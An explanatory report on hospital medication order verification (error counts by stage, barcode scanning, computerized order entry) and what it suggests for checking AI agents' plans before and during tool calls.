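# Separating intent from execution in AI agents: lessons from medication order verification

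## How does a medication order become a dose, and what matches it in an AI agent?

Medication order verification is the review of a drug order before a hospital gives the drug. In most American hospitals, a doctor types the order into a computer, a pharmacist reads it and either approves or questions it, and a nurse gives the drug to the patient. The order records the doctor's decision before the patient gets the drug, so other people can still check and change it.

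Some AI agents follow a similar sequence. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as sending an email or changing a database. In one common design, a language model writes a plan, a person or a program checks it, and the agent acts only after the check. Designers hope the check will prevent harmful actions. Experiments on such agents are recent and fairly few, but hospital researchers have been counting medication errors stage by stage since the early 1990s, and much of their data concerns this same arrangement of a written instruction and a check.

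### One order, from decision to dose

The guidance for US hospital inspectors in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) names five stages: prescribing, transcribing and verifying, dispensing, administering, and monitoring. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the federal insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, and hospitals that want its money must meet its conditions.)

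A patient who takes lamotrigine (Lamictal) at home to prevent seizures comes to the hospital with a broken hip. The doctor must decide whether to continue the drug and at what dose. A nurse or pharmacist compiles a list of the patient's home medicines from two sources. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes this routine in hospitals in the United States and Finland. After considering the list and the patient's condition, the doctor decides on 150 mg by mouth, twice a day. Nobody else can check this decision yet because only the doctor knows it.

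Order entry records the medication order, which is an instruction to give a named patient a particular drug at a stated dose, route and frequency. CMS also asks for the date and time, the prescriber's name and, where the dose depends on them, the patient's age and weight. In computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the doctor fills in these items on a structured form, and the software may suggest a usual dose. With paper orders, someone at the pharmacy or on the ward had to read the doctor's handwriting and copy the order into another record, a step called transcription. With CPOE, the pharmacy receives what the doctor typed. The practice is now close to universal in the United States. TechTarget reported that 90% of hospitals in 2025 met the order-entry standard of the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades hospitals on safety, up from 66% in 2018.

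While the doctor is still at the screen, software compares the new order with other data about the patient. *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website PSNet, lists the usual comparisons: the patient's allergies, the other drugs on the chart, and laboratory results. If a blood test suggests that the patient's kidneys are failing, an order for a drug that can damage kidneys may set off a warning. The doctor can often proceed despite the warning, which researchers call an alert override.

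Next the order goes to a pharmacist, who checks some of the same things as the alerts (allergies, interactions, dose) and also judges whether the treatment makes sense for this patient, which fixed rules handle badly. Suppose the patient with the broken hip ran out of tablets a month ago. Lamotrigine can cause a dangerous rash in people who start on a full dose, so after a long gap the treatment has to begin again at a low one. The order for 150 mg looks normal on the screen. A pharmacist who knew about the gap would call the doctor and, under the CMS guidance, record the discussion and its outcome.

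US inspectors expect this review before the first dose of nearly every drug. CMS exempts emergencies, and Shermock and colleagues explain that waiting for the pharmacist could harm a critically ill patient more than skipping the review. They also list an exception for drugs that a patient receives with a physician present. Where the pharmacy closes at night, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires another qualified professional to review the order, and a pharmacist to go through all such orders once the pharmacy reopens. In most of Finland in 2023, by contrast, pharmacists reviewed only certain orders, such as those for especially dangerous drugs, and only on weekdays. Nurses there could give the drug before a pharmacist had seen the order.

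Many American wards then dispense common drugs from an automated cabinet, a set of locked drawers under computer control. When the nurse requests the patient's lamotrigine, the cabinet's software checks the request against the list of verified orders and releases the drug only if it finds a match. In urgent cases, the nurse can bypass this check too, using an override to take an antidote or the drugs for inserting a breathing tube. The system displays the override so that staff can match it to a doctor's order later. The pharmacy sends up whatever the cabinet does not stock, usually in single-dose, bar-coded packets.

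The last comparison happens at the bedside. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the packet, and the software checks both against the order. Any discrepancy triggers a sound or an on-screen message, according to ECRI's *Bar-Coded Medication Administration Systems* (2020). If everything matches, the nurse gives the tablet, and the electronic record shows who received what and when. For drugs given by drip, nurses in some US hospitals also scan the infusion pump, so that the settings from the verified order load automatically instead of being entered by hand. Afterwards, staff monitor the patient for the drug's effects.

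Nursing practice has an older version of the bedside check, the "five rights": right patient, right medication, right dose, right route, and right time. As CMS words them, the nurse should confirm both that the dose matches the prescription and that the prescribed dose is safe. A scanner can check the match, but someone has to question the order to check that the dose is safe.

### Errors, injuries and near misses

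Hospital studies use several terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. The broadest is medication error. *About Medication Errors*, from the US coordinating council NCC MERP, gives the standard definition and describes it as any preventable event that may lead to patient harm or inappropriate use of a drug, at any stage from prescribing to monitoring. An event can count as an error even if no one is harmed. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* gives the example of an order for the antibiotic amoxicillin that omits the route. Most likely someone asks for the route or guesses it correctly, and the patient is fine.

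An adverse drug event (ADE) is an injury caused by a drug, and it is preventable if it resulted from an error. If a nurse runs the antibiotic vancomycin into a vein too fast and the patient's blood pressure drops, that is a preventable ADE. A first allergic reaction in someone with no known allergy is also an ADE, but it is not preventable because nobody made an error.

The potential ADE lies between the two. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, use the term for an error that could have injured the patient but did not, either by chance or because somebody caught it. In the first case, a patient might receive the wrong dose and come to no harm. In the second, called an interception, someone catches the error before it reaches the patient, as when a nurse notices that the doctor has ordered a drug to which the patient has a known allergy and stops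 the order.

A count of potential ADEs includes both errors that a safeguard caught and errors that happened to cause no harm. Only the caught errors are evidence that the safeguard works.

### Slips, mistakes and the written order

Research on human error sorts the same events differently, by what the person intended. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the influential American report *To Err Is Human* (National Academies Press), takes this scheme from the psychologist James Reason. A slip is a failure to carry out a correct intention, as when a doctor means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong, as when a doctor misdiagnoses a patient and so prescribes the wrong drug. Reason uses a third term, lapse, for failures of memory. The chapter warns that slips are not necessarily minor, since patients die from them too.

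When a process includes a written order, it also matters whether an error occurred in producing the order or in carrying it out. A capture error is an order that doesn't match what the doctor wanted, or that accurately records a wrong decision. An execution error is an action that departs from a correct order.

Slips and mistakes can each cause either a capture error or an execution error. The terms can be confusing because Reason's followers call any slip an "error of execution", meaning that the person failed to execute an intention. But a doctor who means 1 mg and writes 10 mg has made a capture error, because the order is now wrong and a nurse who follows it exactly will deliver an overdose. If the order is correctly written for 1 mg and the nurse's hand slips while setting the pump, that is an execution error. A mistake can also cause an execution error. The nurse who gave vancomycin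 too fast may have done so deliberately, not knowing the danger, and if the order specified a slow infusion, that mistaken belief led to an execution error.

Capture errors come in two kinds, and Aronson (2009), in *Medication errors*, argues for naming them separately. A "prescribing fault" is a failure in deciding what to prescribe, while a "prescription error" is a failure in writing it down, such as when a doctor who means to prescribe the heart drug diltiazem writes diazepam, a sedative. Aronson considers the usual phrase "prescribing errors" ambiguous because it covers both. The difference matters when designing a check. Showing the doctor the finished order again might well expose the diazepam mistake, but it will do little about a bad decision, because the doctor will see that the order matches what they intended and confirm it.

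The bedside scan checks execution by comparing the action with the record, so it can't detect errors in the record itself. In a case described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a patient had an order for Lamictal, 150 mg twice a day, the same order as in the example above. The pharmacy copied it into the bar-code system as lamivudine, an antiviral drug for HIV. A nurse verified the entry as correct, and from then on both the dispensing cabinet and the bar-code scan showed a match. A doctor noticed the error while reading through the patient's medication list. The original order was correct, but the scanner used the pharmacy's incorrect copy.

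### The same steps in an agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text. That text affects the world only through a tool call, a short structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. The request names a tool, such as an email program, and supplies the details, such as the recipient and the message. The tool call corresponds to the moment when the patient swallows the tablet.

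Many agents choose one tool call, check the result, and then choose the next, so there may be no written plan to review. The alternative is to write the whole plan first. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe the parts of this design in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. A planner, usually a capable language model, turns the user's request into a list of steps, often in a fixed format that gives each step a description and the tool it needs. An executor, which can be a smaller model or plain code, then carries out the steps one by one. Some systems add a verifier, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, to inspect the plan before the executor starts.

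The stored list of steps is the plan record, and inspecting it is the plan check. Together they make up the plan stage. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send the March sales figures to the finance team. The plan record might have three steps: find the file, copy out the totals, and email them to the finance mailing list. If the planner writes down the company-wide mailing list instead, that is a capture error, and someone reading the plan could spot it. If the plan is right but the executor attaches the wrong file, that is an execution error. Catching it takes an execution check, which compares each action with the approved plan as the agent acts, because the error doesn't appear in the plan.

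Capture and execution errors can be identified using only the human user's wishes, a written plan, and a list of what the agent did, without deciding whether a language model really has intentions. Applying Reason's categories of slips and mistakes to an agent would require deciding that, because he defines both by what the person meant to do.

| Hospital step | What it compares | Counterpart in an agent |
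|---|---|---|
| Doctor's decision | The patient's condition with the possible treatments | The user's request and the planner's choice of steps |
| Order entry | Nothing yet; it creates the order | Writing the plan record |
| Automatic alerts | The order with allergies, other drugs and test results | Plan check by fixed rules |
| Pharmacist verification | The order with the patient's overall treatment | Plan check by a person or a second model |
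| Dispensing | The nurse's request with the verified orders | Giving the executor only the tools that the current step needs |
| Administration with bar-code scanning | The patient and the packet with the order | Tool call, with an execution check |
| Monitoring | The patient's response with the expected effect | Looking at the results, and sometimes making a new plan |

The first row is the weakest match. In a hospital, the doctor who makes the decision usually writes the order too, but an agent's user relies on a model to write the plan, and the model can misinterpret the request. This kind of error has no close hospital equivalent, except perhaps the old transcription step.

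Still, the two arrangements are similar enough to raise the same two questions. Does recording a plan and checking it before anyone acts reduce the number of harmful actions? What new errors do the record and the check introduce?

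## Where do medication errors begin, and which are caught in time?

Whether checks on an order prevent harm depends on how many errors start at each stage and how many of those someone catches. In 1993, a team counted both at two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, and published the results as two papers in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen, Laird and colleagues, 1995) counted the injuries and near misses. The other paper, by Leape and colleagues, traced them to individual errors.

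### The Boston count

The study covered 4,031 adult admissions to 11 wards, five of them intensive care units, over six months. Nurse investigators visited each ward at least once a day, asked the staff about errors and injuries, and read every patient's chart. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed each person involved and promised that the answers would not lead to discipline. Two physicians then independently judged whether the event was an ADE, a potential ADE or neither.

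They found 247 ADEs, of which 70 came from errors, and 194 potential ADEs, so 264 events involved an error. None of the preventable injuries was fatal, but 42% of the serious and life-threatening injuries were preventable, compared with 18% of the milder ones.

A group of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and administrators met every two weeks to decide at which of four stages each event had gone wrong. They could assign one event to several stages, so they counted 334 errors in the 264 events.

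| Stage | Errors | Contributed to an injury | No injury, but nobody caught it | Caught before reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 (48%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 (33%) |
| Dispensing | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 (34%) |
| Administration | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 (2%) |
| All stages | 334 | 87 | 156 | 91 (27%) |

Doctors writing orders and nurses giving drugs made almost the same number of errors. Staff caught nearly half of the ordering errors but almost none of the errors in giving drugs. Of all the errors caught, nurses caught 86% and pharmacists 12%. Nurses caught 55 of the ordering errors and pharmacists caught eight.

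Leape and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of people who handled an order after the doctor wrote it. Someone copied the order, a pharmacist filled it, and a nurse read it before giving the drug, so each had a chance to notice a problem. A nurse who picked up the wrong vial at the bedside was usually the last person to handle it. Most nurses also worked alone most of the time, so few colleagues could have seen the error.

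Each extra person who handles an order can also make errors, as Leape and colleagues acknowledge. Transcription and dispensing account for 78 errors in the table, and no one caught 52 of them. But only six of the 87 errors that contributed to injuries came from these two stages.

Staff caught some kinds of ordering error much more often than others, so the number of handlers can't be the whole explanation. They caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses (70%), but only 28 of the other 80 ordering errors (35%). This is probably because people who know the usual dose can often recognize a wrong one just by reading the order, while an order for a drug that is unsuitable for a particular patient may look normal.

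In 78 of the 130 ordering errors, the main cause was that the doctor didn't know enough about the drug or the patient, for example that the patient's kidneys were failing. Slips and memory lapses, such as ordering 1 g of the sedative lorazepam instead of 1 mg, accounted for only 14. So most of the erroneous orders probably recorded a wrong decision accurately, and to catch one, a second person had to know something the doctor did not. In 15 cases, doctors ordered a drug even though the patient's chart documented an allergy to it. Nurses stopped ten of those orders and gave the drug to the other five patients.

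### An action that takes effect at once

An agent's tool call, like the nurse's dose, is the last step, so no one can catch an error later before it takes effect. If the agent that emails the sales figures attaches the wrong file, the recipients are the first people who can notice. Only an execution check that runs before the call can stop the error.

This applies less to actions that don't take effect immediately. When an agent saves an email as a draft or queues a database change for the evening, someone has time to check it. An error at that point is more like a dispensing error, which staff in Boston caught about a third of the time.

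The 48% figure should not be applied to plan checks. Nurses made most of those catches, and they knew the patient, had their own training in drugs, and would have to give the dose themselves. A model that reads another model's plan may have none of these advantages. The 2% figure is still relevant, at least as a warning about what happens when nothing checks the last human or machine decision before it takes effect.

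### How far to trust the Boston figures

The 2% catch rate for administration errors looks suspiciously low, partly because of the counting method. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, Leape and colleagues recorded three errors, reasoning that each person could have prevented it. If the nurse had refused to give the drug, they would not have recorded an administration error. This type of administration error therefore has a catch rate of zero by definition.

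Staff caught few administration errors, even excluding events in which a nurse may have passed on someone else's error. Errors occurred at more than one stage in 55 of the 264 events. If this happened in all 55, excluding them would leave at least 71 administration errors, of which staff caught at most two, or under 3%.

Counting by stage has a larger effect on where the errors seem to begin. Ordering and administration each account for just under half of the 87 errors that contributed to injuries. Bates and colleagues instead report percentages of the preventable injuries, with 56% at ordering and 34% at administration. Their percentages across all stages add up to 100, which suggests they assigned each injury to a single stage, so an overdose that a doctor ordered and a nurse gave would count only once.

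The overall catch rate also depends on which events are counted. AHRQ's *System and equipment changes could reduce hospital medication errors*, a summary from the US government's health research agency, reports that staff caught 83 of the 194 potential ADEs, or 43%. Potential ADEs exclude every error that injured someone. When those errors are included, staff caught 31% of all 264 events.

A successful correction may also leave no trace. Leape and colleagues give the example of a doctor who dictates a wrong order by telephone, then changes it when the nurse objects. If the nurse hasn't yet written the order down, no record of the error exists. The same could happen when a pharmacist phones a doctor about a strange dose and receives a new order. The investigators made their daily rounds on the wards, so they were probably more likely to miss routine corrections inside the pharmacy than corrections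 by nurses. The pharmacists' 12% may well be too low for that reason. Eight caught orders in six months would be remarkably few for the pharmacies of two large hospitals.

Ordering methods have changed too. Doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand, and only about 12% were entered by computer. Of the 40 transcription errors, 29 were slips in copying, a step that computerized order entry largely removes. Both hospitals were large academic centers, and nearly half of the wards gave intensive care, so an ordinary community hospital could have a different mix of errors.

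### What newer counts add

Drugs are still a leading source of harm in hospitals. In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates, Levine, Salmasian and colleagues (2023) reviewed a sample of 2018 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals and attributed 39% of adverse events to drugs, more than to surgery and other procedures. Newer figures for each stage conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

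In England, far more medication errors occur at administration than at any other stage. Elliott, Camacho, Faria and colleagues (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error*, combined error rates from British studies into a national estimate of 237 million errors a year. Connelly and Cotterell (2021), in *Medication errors: where do they happen?*, chart that estimate by stage, with 54% of errors at administration, 21% at prescribing, 16% at dispensing and 7% at monitoring. Care homes account for 71% of the administration errors, but administration is also where most hospital errors occur. English hospitals account for about 47 million errors of all kinds. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, put administration errors in those hospitals at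 some 37 million a year, which is nearly four in five of the hospital total.

In studies that count injuries, prescribing is the most common source. A World Health Organization review, *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care*, pooled 100 studies from rich and poor countries. According to QUAMED's *Raffaella's Literature Update*, the review found that 53% of the preventable harm arose at ordering or prescribing and 36% at monitoring or reporting. The Boston researchers had no monitoring stage and assigned most failures to monitor a patient to the doctor's ordering, so their figure for ordering includes some of what the WHO review counts under monitoring.

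These results are compatible if most bedside errors are minor. Mahmoud and colleagues estimated that 7.5% of administration errors in English hospitals had moderate or severe potential for harm, and Leape and colleagues likewise found that errors of timing or frequency seldom injured anyone. A tablet given two hours late and an order for ten times the right dose each count as one error. Injuries are therefore a better guide than raw error counts for deciding where to put a check, and they point more strongly to the order.

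Where errors seem to begin depends as much on how researchers look for them as on how they define them. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, cites data from order-entry systems in which prescribing accounts for 63.6% of errors. The software stores every order, so prescribing errors are easy to find afterwards, whereas a nurse's error at the bedside may leave no record there. Observers who watched staff in a Tehran intensive care unit, without revealing what they were looking for, found more errors at administration (9.8%) than at prescribing (6.8%). An audit of an AI agent could have the same bias if the system stores every plan but keeps poor logs of what the executor did.

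Two studies from northwest Ethiopia are more like the Boston study because they counted errors among patients on particular wards. *Clinical Factors Associated With Patterns of Medication Errors Among Pediatric Hospitalized Patients* (2026) reports 254 errors among 358 children, 40% at prescribing and 33% at administration. These shares are close to Boston's 39% and 38%, although the Ethiopian study also counted monitoring as a stage.

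The other study, *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward* (2023), reports that nearly 98% of 491 errors reached the patient, which means that staff caught about 11. Prescribing errors affected 117 patients. Even if all 11 catches were of prescribing errors, the catch rate for that stage would be under 10%, compared with 48% in Boston. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that early errors are easy to catch only if someone is looking for them.

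### Scanning at the bedside

Hospitals responded to uncaught administration errors by adding a check just before the patient receives the drug. When a nurse scans the patient's wristband, the software finds that patient's current orders. When the nurse scans the packet, a drug database supplies the product's name and strength. The software then looks for an order for the same drug with a matching dose and a scheduled time close to the current time.

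The best-known measurement of the effect is by Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*. They studied an academic medical center as it introduced scanning ward by ward, together with an electronic record of the drugs each patient was due to receive. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, some on wards with the system and some on wards without it. The team also checked 3,082 transcribed orders.

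Nurses made errors other than timing errors in 11.5% of doses without the system (776 errors) and 6.8% with it (495 errors), a relative reduction of 41%. Potential adverse drug events (ADEs) from these errors fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potential ADEs from bad timing did not change significantly. Transcription errors fell from 6.1% of orders to none.

Transcription errors disappeared because the new system transferred orders electronically and nobody had to copy them, so that result is weak evidence for scanning itself. The fall in administration errors is better evidence for an execution check, although the electronic record may also have contributed. The researchers did not assign wards at random, so other changes in the hospital could explain part of the improvement. They measured errors and potential injuries, not actual injuries. Even so, a drop this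 large across 14,000 directly observed doses is hard to dismiss, and it came at the stage where staff in Boston had caught almost nothing.

The study by Poon and colleagues also casts doubt on the Boston total. Leape and colleagues estimated that patients on their wards received about 700,000 doses, which gives roughly five serious errors per 10,000 doses across all stages. Before scanning, the observers in the later study recorded 310 potential ADEs per 10,000 doses from administration alone, excluding timing errors. Different judgments about what could injure a patient may explain some of this sixtyfold gap, but most of it probably arises because the later observers watched nurses work instead of relying on reports and charts. If so, the Boston investigators missed many administration errors, and since nobody had noticed those errors, the true catch rate at that stage was even lower than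 2%.

Later research, summarized by Mahmoud and colleagues from four systematic reviews, suggests that scanning may reduce errors of drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing. Staff sometimes skip the scan or work around it, which can create new risks. Results vary widely between studies, most of which come from the United States, where hospital pharmacies usually supply single doses in bar-coded packets. British wards more often keep drugs in the manufacturer's boxes, and patients bring in their own medicines, which may carry different bar codes from the hospital's stock. Mahmoud and colleagues planned to watch nurses give 1,200 doses at each of three English hospital organizations to find out how well scanning works under those conditions.

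Even perfect scanning can't catch a wrong order, as when a hospital's scanner confirmed a 38½-tablet overdose of an antibiotic. In the Boston table, nobody caught 67 of the ordering errors, and 41 of those contributed to injuries. A flawless scanner would have confirmed nearly all of them.

The people who caught ordering errors had to question the order itself instead of checking the drug against it. This is hard even for an experienced nurse. In an Australian study, *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (2024), hospital staff said that nurses often struggled to spot errors the ordering software had helped cause, because they had to work out from the screen what the doctor had meant.

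An execution check on an agent also misses errors in the plan. If the planner mistakenly lists the company-wide mailing list as the recipient of the sales figures and the reviewer approves the plan, the tool call matches the plan and the email goes out.

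## What did structured order entry prevent?

Bedside scanning can't fix a wrong order, so hospitals also tried to keep doctors from writing one. Their main tool was computerized order entry (CPOE), which has some features that make the order clearer and others that check the doctor's decision. In Boston, most ordering errors came from doctors who didn't know enough about the drug or the patient, and a clearer order does little to prevent those errors.

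### What each feature does

Required fields are the simplest feature. *Using information technology to reduce rates of medication errors in hospitals* explains that every order must include a dose, a route and a frequency, so a doctor can't submit the amoxicillin order without a route. This prevents omissions but not wrong choices, because a doctor who mistakenly thinks a route is correct will enter it and the order will look complete.

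Typed orders also remove the ambiguity of handwriting, and they always identify the prescriber, so a pharmacist with a question knows whom to call. Legibility may improve the decision too, though only indirectly, because a nurse or pharmacist has to be able to read a dose to question it.

Standard dose choices affect both what dose a doctor decides on and how it is recorded. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which a doctor who selects the diabetes drug metformin can pick a ready-made order for a 500 mg tablet by mouth, in the morning after food. A doctor who picks from such a list is less likely to order 1 g of lorazepam instead of 1 mg, and one who has forgotten the usual dose can see it. But the usual dose doesn't suit every patient. A patient who stopped taking lamotrigine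 a month ago needs a low starting dose, and a list of common doses gives the doctor no reason to think of that.

Automatic transmission removes the copying step, so the order and the decision behind it arrive unchanged. It doesn't make the order clearer or the decision better. How much it helps depends on how much copying there was before. In Boston, there were 40 transcription errors to remove. In the Australian hospitals that Westbrook and colleagues studied, nurses gave drugs straight from the paper chart the doctor had written on, so there was no transcription step to remove.

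Only the automatic checks test the decision itself. They can supply a fact the doctor didn't know, such as that the patient's kidneys are failing. A dose limit catches both slips and mistakes, because 1 g of lorazepam exceeds it whether the doctor mistyped the dose or believed it was right.

These checks need accurate data, and one of the Australian systems would not complete an order until someone had recorded the patient's allergy status. The alerts also need to reach the person who made the decision. On ward rounds at one of the hospitals, senior doctors decided on the treatment and told junior doctors to enter the order. The senior doctors never saw the alerts, and the junior doctors ignored most of them.

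### Fewer errors in Boston, but nearly as many injuries

The study that did most to interest hospitals in order entry came from Brigham and Women's, one of the two Boston hospitals in the 1993 count. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape, Cullen and colleagues, 1998) compared six medical and surgical units over six months before the hospital introduced the software and nine months afterwards. According to PSNet's summary, the system had many checks for its time. It displayed relevant laboratory results during ordering, checked doses against a normal range, and looked for conflicts with allergies, other drugs and test results.

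The researchers counted serious errors that nobody intercepted, meaning errors that injured a patient or could have done so.

| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that nobody caught | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |
| Those that injured the patient (preventable ADEs) | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Those that could have injured the patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |

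Nearly all of the improvement was in errors that had hurt nobody. The fall in injuries could be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the software had no effect on injuries (P = 0.37). But there were too few injuries for the study to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

Still, the share of uncaught serious errors that injured someone rose from 44% before order entry to 80% afterwards. If the software had prevented harmful and harmless errors in equal proportion, that share would have stayed about the same. Perhaps it was better at preventing errors that looked dangerous on the chart than errors that caused injuries, many of which may have come from poor decisions.

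The 55% decline may not be due entirely to order entry. Errors fell at every stage, including administration, where order entry doesn't directly affect what nurses do. Clearer orders may have helped nurses, but the hospital may also have changed in other ways between the two periods. Westbrook and colleagues point out that without control wards, there is no way to tell how much of the decline came from the software. The study's randomized comparison tested an additional team intervention, which gave pharmacists a different role in half of the units and had no measurable benefit beyond that of order entry.

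### What the pooled studies found

Radley, Wasserman and colleagues (2013), in *Reduction in medication errors in hospitals*, pooled nine American studies and estimated that entering an order through CPOE lowers the chance of an error on that order by 48% (95% confidence interval 41% to 55%). About 26% of hospital drug orders in the United States went through CPOE in 2008, so they estimated that it prevented 12.5% of medication errors that year, or about 17.4 million, with bounds of 88,000 and 27 million.

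The 48% is an average over very different studies. Error rates before order entry ranged from 3 to 434 per 1,000 orders, a range too wide to come from differences in hospital safety alone, because the researchers defined errors and looked for them in different ways. Eight of the nine studies found a decrease in errors. The ninth, in children, found a rise from 18 to 22 errors per 1,000 orders, which could have been chance, but it also found fewer serious errors that went uncaught. Radley and colleagues had too little data to pool the results on injuries and considered it unclear whether fewer errors meant less harm.

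Three later reviews did pool injuries. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) covers only adults. *Effect of Electronic Prescribing Strategies on Medication Error and Harm in Hospital* (Roumeliotis, Sniderman, Adams-Webber and colleagues, 2019) includes children and separate decision-support programs, which advise on treatment without handling the order. *Electronic prescribing systems and their impact on patient safety in hospitals* (Gates, Raban and Westbrook, 2021), a briefing for Australia's health-care safety commission, reports a review by the same three researchers and two colleagues.

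| Review | Medication errors | Preventable ADEs |
|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues, 2013 | −48% (9 studies) | Not pooled |
| Nuckols and colleagues, 2014 | −54% (16 studies) | −53% (6 studies; range −69% to −29%) |
| Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2019 | −76% (11 studies) | −45% (3 studies; range −70% to +1%) |
| Gates and colleagues, 2021 | Significant fall in 9 of 10 studies | +22% (5 studies; range −82% to +738%) |

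The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only Nuckols and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in preventable injuries, but the 2019 estimate is close to theirs and narrowly misses significance. The 2019 review did find a significant 48% fall in all drug injuries, preventable or not, though from only two studies. The 2021 interval is so wide that it is compatible with almost any effect, so it doesn't contradict the other two estimates. The figures suggest that injuries probably fall, but the size of the fall has not been measured well.

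Reviews of narrower settings report larger reductions in errors. *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* reports an 81% reduction in chemotherapy errors, and Gates and colleagues cite a pooled reduction of 85% in intensive care. The intensive care review also found 12% fewer deaths, but Roumeliotis and colleagues found no significant change when they pooled deaths across a wider range of hospital settings.

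Most of these studies compared one period with another in the same hospital. Roumeliotis and colleagues found 11 randomized trials, but all tested separate decision-support programs and none measured medication errors. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (2025) put the reduction in errors at only 15%, but its trials include comparisons, such as a computerized insulin program against a paper one, that don't measure the effect of replacing handwritten orders with structured ones.

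Error counts can also be a poor measure of harm. In two of the studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled, medication errors rose after the switch to order entry, while preventable injuries fell significantly. The software may have created many low-risk errors, such as duplicate orders, while preventing a few dangerous ones, or it may have made errors easier to find.

### Which errors disappeared in Sydney

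To show which errors order entry prevents, a study has to sort them by type rather than report only an average. Westbrook and colleagues did this at two teaching hospitals in Sydney, each introducing a different commercial system. Hospital A installed its system on one geriatric ward and used three wards that stayed on paper as controls. Hospital B installed its system on a psychiatry ward and a cardiology ward and had no controls.

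Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the medication charts every day, covering 3,291 admissions before and after the change. They counted an error even if the ward's own pharmacist had already corrected it. The study therefore measures errors in what doctors wrote, which this report calls capture errors, and not errors in what patients received.

The reviewers called an error procedural if the order was unclear or incomplete, or if it broke the legal rules for prescriptions. Clinical errors included the wrong drug, dose or route, duplicated treatment, and dangerous interactions. Before the change, almost three-quarters of all errors were procedural.

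| Errors per admission | New system: before | New system: after | Control wards: before | Control wards: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 3.03 | 0.25 | 5.78 | 4.94 |
| Clinical | 1.02 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| Serious, both types | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Serious procedural | 0.08 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Serious clinical | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Procedural errors fell by 90% at Hospital A and 94% at Hospital B. On the control wards they fell only slightly, so the software almost certainly caused most of the decline. Clinical errors rose on all three wards with the new systems, although the rise was statistically significant on only one.

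Serious errors fell by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 17% on the control wards. About two-thirds of the decline came from serious procedural errors, which dropped from 81 to 3, so the 44% overstates how many dangerous decisions the software prevented. An unclear order can still be as dangerous as a wrong one if a nurse has to guess the dose. Serious clinical errors fell by 23%, hardly more than the 21% on wards that still used paper.

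### Errors that the software helped cause

Clinical errors did not fall, partly because the new systems introduced new errors. The reviewers classified an error as system-related if the software's design had contributed to it and another cause, such as lack of knowledge, was unlikely. An example is ordering an unsuitable drug that sits next to the likely choice on a drop-down menu. Of the 1,029 errors on the wards with the new systems, 358 (35%) were system-related. Nearly all of these were clinical errors, and 11 were serious.

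Without the system-related errors, the clinical error rate would have fallen from 1.02 to 0.83 per admission instead of rising to 1.39. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that these errors were a major reason why the software failed to reduce clinical errors. That is fair, but 0.83 is probably too low an estimate of the error rate with a better-designed system. It excludes slips that the software encouraged, while the earlier rate of 1.02 includes any slips that the paper chart encouraged. The fall from 1.02 to 0.83 is also only 19%, while clinical errors on the control wards fell by 21% without the software.

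Leaving out system-related errors can reverse a result. Without them, wrong-route errors at Hospital A fell by 91%, from 0.11 to 0.01 per admission. But the software helped cause another 0.16 per admission, so doctors ordered the wrong route more often than before. Wrong-strength errors at the same hospital fell from 0.27 to about 0.04 with system-related errors included. At Hospital B they rose from 0.06 to 0.24. A structured choice of strength seems to have reduced errors in one design and increased them in another.

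The two systems also had different automatic checks, which allows a rough test of whether alerts improve decisions. Hospital B's software warned doctors when a new order duplicated an existing treatment, and duplicated treatments there fell by 70%. They fell by 38% on the control wards and not at all on the Hospital A ward, whose system had no such warning. But Hospital A's alerts for severe drug interactions produced no detectable drop in interaction errors. Both hospitals had allergy alerts, but allergy errors were too rare before and after to show much about the alerts' effect. Of the three types of alert, only the duplicate-treatment warning has reasonable evidence behind it, and software can find duplicates by comparing two orders.

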